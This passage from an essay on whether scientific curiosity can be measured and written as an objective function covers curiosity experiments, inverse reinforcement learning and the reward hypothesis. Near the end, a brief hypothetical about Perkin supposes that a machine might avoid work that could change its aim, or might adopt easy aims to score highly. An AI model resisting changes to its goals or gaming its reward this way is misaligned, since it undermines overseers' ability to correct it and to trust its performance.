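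The explanation is plausible, but the study measured papers and prizes, not whether scientists hoped to win. A curious or overconfident scientist would also take more risks than citations justify. The prizes also don't show how many scientists took the same risks and failed. *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners* (Tian et al., 2025) found that prizewinners are more innovative than comparable scientists who don't win, and that the gap peaks in the year of the prize but lasts for the rest of their careers. This fits the prize motive less well, because someone who took risks only to win a prize would have less reason to continue afterwards. However, winners can also take risks more safely, and they may hope for a bigger prize.

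The publication data are also evidence about the division of labour. Foster and colleagues calculate that there were 22 times as many possible new links as known ones in 1983 and 188 times as many in 2008, but the share of research devoted to each strategy hardly changed. If scientists were dividing up the work efficiently, we might expect them to respond to such a large increase in opportunities, even if most of the possible links were worthless. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) found in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* that biomedical scientists tend to stay near molecules that are already important.

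So Kitcher's explanation may account for some individual choices that look unreasonable, but the incentives in biomedicine don't seem to produce enough of them, and part of the puzzle is why scientists make so few. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* describes the pressure on young researchers to publish often as one likely cause. James Evans, who worked on both studies, suggests rewarding whole groups, or funding scientists instead of projects so they can balance risky and safe work.

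### Experiments on curiosity

Laboratory experiments can remove salaries, prizes and citations as motives. In many of them, people ask for information about a future event even though they can't use it. In a 2009 experiment with trivia questions, Min Jeong Kang and colleagues found that people spent more of a limited supply of tokens, or waited longer, for answers they were more curious about. The tokens spent or seconds waited measure how much people value useless information. However, trivia answers take only a few seconds to read, and a research project may take years.

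Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) studied choices over a longer period in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*. They had 382 people play an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned whether the guess was right. In three families, the monster's appearance determined the food, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the food was random, so that family worked much like instrument B.

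After some practice with every family, the players had 250 turns to use as they wished. The researchers told one group to choose freely, and the other to learn as much as possible about all the families and to expect a test. The table shows how each group divided its time. Choosing at random would give 25% for each family.

| Rule for the monster's food | Free choice | Expecting a test |
|---|---|---|
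| One feature varies and decides | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| Two features vary and one decides | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Two features decide together | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Random | 23.4% | 36.9% |

People who were trying to learn spent the most time on the family with random food, where there was no rule to learn. They didn't know that the food was random, and a person who suspects a complicated rule has a reason to keep looking, so their choice differs from the noisy TV problem it resembles. Among those who could choose freely, 52 of 186 mastered all three learnable families, although nobody had asked them to. Among those trying to learn, 88 of 196 did.

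Ten and colleagues then compared mathematical models of the players' choices. The best models combined a player's recent success rate in a family with her learning progress there. The success rate helped explain why players avoided easy families, and learning progress helped explain why some moved away from the random family. This supports the idea behind Oudeyer's robots, and Oudeyer was on the team.

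Even the best model in a comparison can leave most of what people do unexplained. The researchers also tested how well a player's taste for difficulty predicted how much she had learned by the end. Players who chose families of intermediate difficulty did best, but a formula that included this preference, the player's initial performance and her instructions explained only about 16% of the variation in final scores. The rest came from other factors, such as differences in memory or effort.

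Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found a similar mixture of motives. They let people explore environments that contained noisy but learnable sequences. People were more likely to stay in environments where they were making more progress. When they moved, they chose the next environment based on both how much progress they expected and how new it looked, so a model with only one curiosity reward would have missed part of their behaviour.

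It is also unclear which formula for learning progress people follow. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, notes that the theory has no standard definition and that several calculations could count as progress. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue for measuring the size of a change in performance in either direction. Suppose a player's success rate with one family drops from 80% to 60%. The ordinary formula counts this as negative progress and implies that she should leave, while the absolute value implies that she should stay, perhaps because the rule has changed and there is something new to learn. Chartouny and colleagues call for experiments to distinguish these interpretations.

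Curiosity may also be separate from the willingness to act on it. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that the effort people expect to make doesn't affect how curious they are. If this holds for research, a scientist could be equally curious about an easy project and a hard one and still choose the easy one because it takes less effort. Her choice would not show that she was less curious about the hard project.

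People may also want to gain new abilities. In 2023 Franziska Brändle and colleagues studied 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, an online game in which players begin with four elements and combine them to make up to 720 objects. The players tended to choose objects that seemed likely to lead to many others, which the researchers treated as a form of empowerment. This tendency disappeared in a version of the game without recognizable objects, so it depended on players' knowledge of the world, which lets them guess, for example, that "human" will combine with more things than "sand" will. A scientist may likewise choose a tool or a model organism because it seems likely to make many later experiments possible, even if it doesn't help answer a question immediately.

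### Comparing agents with people

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, compared curiosity rewards with human play in three Atari games and Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build in a world of blocks. They recorded the experience of several kinds of agent, including curious agents, agents trained on the game's score, one that acted at random and one that did nothing. For each of 26 combinations of agent and game, they calculated how similar the agent's experience was to that of human players:

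similarity = pictures that both the agent and people reached / pictures that either reached

They first simplified the pictures much as Go-Explore does, then calculated how strongly several possible objectives correlated with this similarity. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it explains, and the last column shows the unexplained share.

| Objective | Correlation with similarity to people | Variation left unexplained |
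|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 21% |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 38% |
| Game score | 0.67 | 55% |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 56% |

Input entropy is high when an agent sees many different pictures about equally often. Matusch and colleagues conclude that input entropy and information gain may be better guides than the score for making an agent behave like a human player.

The correlations are impressive, but they may partly come from how the researchers defined the quantities. An agent that reaches more pictures will usually have a higher input entropy and more chances to reach a picture that people reached. Information gain has a similar connection, because it counts each kind of transition between pictures only once. The agent that did nothing had the lowest value on every measure, which would strengthen all the correlations.

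The unexplained 21% is also variation among the agents, not among human choices. Two players could visit the same pictures for different reasons, one to get a high score and the other to see what was behind a door. These games also contain little random noise, and such noise would raise an agent's input entropy without making the agent more like a person.

### The price nobody has measured

These studies estimated several prices, such as the salary that biologists give up to publish and the funding needed to get a scientist to change research direction. The experiments with monsters ranked models of curiosity by how well they fitted people's choices, and the comparison with game-playing agents gave correlations. None of the studies measured how much a scientist would give up to learn the answer to a research question for its own sake. They also reveal almost nothing about scientists persisting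 with a theory against the evidence, because none of them tracked a scientist's beliefs as results came in.

An experiment could estimate more closely how much salary scientists would give up to work on a more interesting project. Researchers could offer scientists pairs of projects that need the same skills and that independent experts consider equally likely to succeed, to help a career and to be useful. Each scientist would say which project interested her more, then choose between them as the researchers varied the salaries. The researchers would also need to ask for her own forecast of each project's success before she chose. If she thought the interesting project was twice as likely to succeed as the experts did, part of the salary she gave up would reflect optimism rather than curiosity.

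## Whether a motive can be inferred from choices

Researchers with a complete record of a scientist's choices, and of what she gave up for each, would still have to work out what she was trying to get. Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and the agent finds the behaviour, whereas the inverse task is to find a reward that an agent could be maximizing, given its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out the problem for machine learning, decades after economists had begun inferring preferences from choices.

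A reward fits the behaviour of a perfect planner if, in every state,

total reward after the chosen action ≥ total reward after any other action

Ng and Russell observed that the same behaviour is usually optimal under many different rewards. It is always optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, because every action then brings a total of 0. They suggested picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but nothing in the behaviour shows that it is the right one.

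Some of the ambiguity in inferring rewards from choices is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as prices in cents lead to the same purchases as prices in dollars. The harder cases are rewards that fit everything an agent has done so far equally well but would lead it to act differently in other situations.

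### Two projects

Suppose a scientist has to choose between two projects. The safe one pays 10 with probability 0.6, so its expected payoff is 6. The odd one pays 20 with probability 0.05, so its expected payoff is 1. She chooses the odd one. Her choice fits at least three explanations:

- She is curious about the odd project, and working on it is worth more than 5 to her.
- She cares only about the payoff but thinks the odd project's chance of success is above 0.3.
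- She isn't maximizing anything. She may have tossed a coin or misread the proposal.

Mixtures fit too. If q is the chance of success she believes in and b is her curiosity bonus, the choice shows only that

20q + b > 6

A chance of 0.25 and a bonus of 2 would be enough to explain her choice. An analyst will conclude that she is curious if he assumes her beliefs are accurate, or that she is optimistic if he assumes she wants only money. The size of the bonus also depends on what satisfies her. If she wants the answer and will get it only if the project succeeds, it has to be worth more than 100 to her, because she expects success only one time in twenty.

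### Any reward fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies the general form of this problem. It models a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

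Any reward fits any behaviour if the observer may freely choose the planner, meaning the model of how a person turns a reward into actions. The proof is that, for any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the observed behaviour. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because a planner can reproduce their behaviour in those situations too.

The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest.

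| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does what the scientist does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |

Suppose the shortest explanation of her behaviour takes 10,000 bits. A short instruction can compute from it what she does in every situation, and another can turn that list into any row of the table. If the two instructions take 50 bits, each absurd explanation takes at most 10,050. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. A scientist who loves discovery and plans well behaves exactly like one who hates discovery and plans as badly as possible, and the two descriptions are about equally long.

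Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the realistic explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify the size of every bias. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They support this claim with examples and call it a conjecture. Their results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is a single symbol.

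The result is a bigger problem for someone who wants to build a scientist's motive into a machine than for someone who only wants to predict her choices. All the explanations that fit her choices predict the same behaviour, and the shortest program that reproduces those choices may well calculate how curious she is along the way. But a machine given her motive would follow the reward without copying her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how they are likely to err, which don't come from the behaviour itself. They note that people often agree about one another's motives and mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

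### Varying the payoffs

With a few such assumptions, experiments can separate the explanations of the scientist's choice. Suppose researchers offer her the same two projects with a smaller payoff for the odd project. The table compares three versions of her. One has a curiosity bonus of 7 and believes the true odds, one has no bonus but believes the chance is 0.4, and one chooses by tossing a coin. The safe project is always worth 6.

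| Payoff if the odd project succeeds | Curious | Optimistic | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Odd (worth 8) | Odd (worth 8) | Either |
| 10 | Odd (worth 7.5) | Safe (odd worth 4) | Either |
| 0 | Odd (worth 7) | Safe (odd worth 0) | Either |

The researchers can also measure a mixture of motives. They raise the value of the safe project until she no longer minds which one she gets. If that value is S and the odd project's payoff is X, then

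S = q · X + b

Measuring S at two different values of X is enough to find q and b. If S is 8 when X is 20 and 7.5 when X is 10, then q is 0.05 and b is 7. If the second measurement is 4 instead of 7.5, then q is 0.4 and b is 0.

This calculation assumes that she values payoffs of 10 and 20 at face value. Suppose success also brings prestige in proportion to the payoff, so that she values each unit at 8. With a payoff of 20 and a true chance of 0.05, the odd project is then worth 0.05 × 160 = 8 to her, the same as if she valued the payoff at face value and believed the chance was 0.4. Halving the payoff halves both results, so no change in X can distinguish the two explanations. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes this as a structural problem because expected utility multiplies beliefs by utilities, so choices under uncertainty contain little information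 about either one separately.

The researchers could get around this by measuring her utilities with lotteries whose odds she knows. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves that a person's ranking of known lotteries determines her utility, apart from the choice of zero and unit. But prestige is harder to offer as a lottery prize than money, and the satisfaction of making a discovery is harder still.

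### Asking for a forecast

The researchers can also ask the scientist for her forecast before she chooses. To encourage an honest answer, they could charge her a penalty of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. If she believes that the chance is 0.05, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.0475, while a forecast of 0.4 would have one of 0.17. If she forecasts 0.05 and still chooses the odd project, optimism can't explain her choice. If she forecasts 0.4, no curiosity is needed to explain it.

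*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) shows why it helps to ask people questions as well as observe their choices. It uses experiments in which people either chose between two cages, A and B, or reported a probability. To infer people's beliefs from their choices alone, the analysis had to treat the reward for a correct decision as known. That is reasonable when an experimenter sets the reward, but a scientist's reward is what researchers are trying to find.

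A scientist's forecast doesn't reveal everything she believes. Two scientists may both give a project a 5% chance, one because the theory is doubtful and the other because the equipment is poor, and they will react differently to a better microscope. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much past behaviour leaves uncertain about an agent's model of the world, and therefore about what it will do when conditions change.

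The forecast also doesn't settle whether the scientist is acting from curiosity or habit. A scientist with a bonus of 7 should switch to the safe project once it is worth more than 8, while one who always picks whatever sounds strangest will never switch. But an analyst could still explain the refusal to switch as the result of an enormous bonus. Most people would call it a habit because they assume that nobody wants anything that much, which is an example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

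### Several environments and typical errors

Watching someone who plans well act in several environments removes some of the ambiguity about her motive. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely redesign how actions lead to states needs only a small number of environments to find her reward, apart from its units. No number of experiments can rule out a reward that is zero everywhere, so Amin and Singh exclude it by definition.

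People don't always take the best action, so many methods assume that they choose better actions more often, according to a fixed formula. Even if this is true, their choices in one environment aren't enough to determine their rewards. Suppose a career has 10 stages with 3 possible actions at each. There are 30 rewards to find, but the frequencies of the actions supply only 20 independent numbers, so 10 values can still be chosen freely. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this to the difficulty of separating immediate rewards from future ones. For example, a student who spends a year learning to run an electron microscope may enjoy the work or may want the results it will make possible.

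An observer can provably recover a person's reward, up to a constant, by watching them act on it with two different degrees of patience or in sufficiently different environments. For example, a student who values only future results should lose interest in the microscope if her contract ends in a month, while one who enjoys using it should carry on. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this approach to several people, but they must all maximize the same reward. It is doubtful that scientists do, since they vary widely in how much pay they would give up for the freedom to publish.

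A researcher can also build typical errors into the model. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates a driver who doesn't notice everything on the road. In one scenario, no adjustment to the rewards the researchers allowed reproduced the driver's behaviour, even when combined with random mistakes and impatience. A model of limited attention would explain the behaviour better. The result must depend on which rewards they allowed, because a reward for doing whatever the driver does would always fit. Still, it suggests a fourth explanation for the scientist's choice of project, which is that the scientist may never have noticed the safe one.

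### Trivial and informative objectives

In one trivial sense, scientific interest can be written as an objective function, because almost any pattern of behaviour can. Suppose a scientist picks odd projects 80% of the time and safe ones the rest. If an analyst gives odd projects a reward of log 0.8 and safe ones a reward of log 0.2, the usual model of noisy choice will reproduce her behaviour exactly, but these rewards only restate how often she chose each kind of project. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that some reward of this kind exists for any behaviour that gives every action some chance, and that it need not be the agent's own.

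Choices fit an objective function in the informative sense when a short formula predicts choices that weren't used to write it. Suppose a scientist makes 1,000 choices between two projects. Listing them takes 1,000 bits. If a formula of 100 bits predicts 90% of them, listing the exceptions efficiently takes about 469 more bits, so the formula saves 431. The formula should also predict what happens when conditions change. If it gives her a bonus proportional to the information she expects to gain, the bonus should shrink as she learns, and she should leave the unusual project at a point that the formula can predict but a table of her past choices can't.

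One reason Ng and Russell gave for inferring rewards is that a reward often describes behaviour much more compactly than a list of actions does. In practice, a compact description may leave out too much. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which brings together work from economics and computer science, warns that the features an analyst chooses will inevitably miss some of what an expert cared about.

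The personal taste models in TIGER fall between the two senses. They can predict a researcher's preferences between new ideas, which a trivial objective could not do, but they don't provide a short rule that someone could read and apply to a different kind of question.

### Preferences that a reward on states can't express

An informative formula usually scores one step at a time. Researchers call a reward Markov if it depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks have no such reward.

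Suppose a laboratory has two samples and two methods, and wants to use a different method on each sample. It doesn't matter which method goes with which. If the state includes only the sample on the bench, both acceptable plans can be optimal only if each method is optimal for each sample. But then using the same method on both samples is also optimal, which the laboratory wanted to avoid. The problem disappears if the state also includes the method used on the other sample.

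Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward could make exactly those behaviours optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and fewer sets had one when the acceptable behaviours differed more from one another. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. So even if a formula for interest can be written for each of two laboratories, there may be no single formula that suits both.

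*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards used together can pick out any chosen group of behaviours that involve no randomness. But the system then needs another rule to combine those rewards into a single objective.

### When a reward is enough

Abel and colleagues' examples raise the question of which goals a reward can express. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove that a Markov reward can represent preferences over histories exactly when those preferences meet five conditions. A history is a complete sequence of observations and actions. The table gives each condition and a way a scientist's preferences might violate it.

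| Condition | What it requires | A possible exception |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two outcomes, she prefers one or is indifferent | She can't rank a deep theorem against a cure |
| Transitivity | If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C | Her preferences go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which she prefers | She limits the total risk of harm |
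| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | She accepts no chance of a volunteer's death for any discovery |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier event may shrink her preference between A and B but can't reverse it | She has already done A and now prefers B |

The first four are the standard conditions for expected utility, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If they hold, there is always a reward that depends on the whole history:

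reward for a step = utility of the history with the step − utility of the history without it

This comes close to the trivial sense of an objective, because computing it may require remembering everything that has ever happened. The fifth condition allows a reward that looks only at the latest step. The value of a history is then

value = reward for the first step + γ × value of the rest

where γ is between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step.

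Ordinary curiosity violates the fifth condition if the state leaves out what the scientist knows. Suppose sequencing the genome of one species is worth 3 to a biologist, sequencing another is worth 2, and repeating either is worth 0. She initially prefers the first species by 1, but after sequencing it she prefers the second by 2. No γ between 0 and 1 can turn a difference of +1 into −2. A reward defined on beliefs avoids the problem because it makes her knowledge part of the state.

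A limit on risk is harder to repair. Suppose a scientist wants the most interesting research that keeps the chance of harm at or below 10%. Project A is very interesting and has a 10% chance of harm. Project B is less interesting and harmless, so she prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she does her chosen project or is assigned project C, which has a 20% chance of harm. Choosing A would bring the total chance of harm to 15%, which is over her limit, while choosing B would bring it to 10%. Her preference switches to B, which violates independence. Replacing the limit with a penalty for harm would satisfy independence, but it would also let a sufficiently interesting result outweigh any amount of harm.

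Completeness may be the most doubtful condition for science. If a funder were indifferent between a theorem and a cure, an extra $1,000 for one project would make the funder prefer it. Often it wouldn't, which suggests that the funder has not ranked the two. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that anyone who accepts that all goals are rewards must deny that goals can be incomparable.

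Bowling and colleagues distinguish a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so they would not count every odd choice as an exception to the theorem. A scientist who violates the independence axiom may have made a mistake. This is a fair defence, but it brings back the problem of the two projects, because somebody has to decide which choices are mistakes.

### When the work changes the aim

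In 1856 the chemist William Perkin was trying to make quinine, a drug for malaria, when he produced a purple dye instead. He gave up quinine and went into dye manufacturing. One explanation is that he had always wanted to make something useful or profitable, and the discovery changed only his beliefs about how to do it. A fixed reward can represent an unchanging aim like that.

The other explanation is that Perkin came to want something he hadn't wanted before. Bowling and colleagues' theorem starts from a single ranking of histories, so it doesn't cover conflicts between two rankings. If a programmer gave a machine Perkin's original aim, the machine would have no reason to value the dye and might avoid work that could change its aim. If the programmer instead rewarded success at whatever aim the machine currently had, the machine could get a high score by adopting easy aims. A higher-level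 reward could specify which changes of aim count as improvements, but writing it would require someone to judge what is worth wanting.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that open-ended evolution is a kind of goal-directed behaviour that differs from pursuing a fixed objective. Science may resemble it, since new instruments and concepts lead to questions that nobody could have ranked beforehand. But scientists may still have a deeper fixed aim, such as understanding.

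Choices alone can't show whether a scientist's aim has stayed the same, because an analyst can always invent a deeper aim that fits them afterward. A fairer test would be to write down the proposed aim before the work begins and use it to predict which new questions the scientist will take up after each result. If the same formula kept predicting her changes of direction, it would be reasonable to say that her aim had stayed the same. If the analyst had to add a term after every surprise, the formula would be an objective function only in the trivial sense that one can be made to fit any series of choices.
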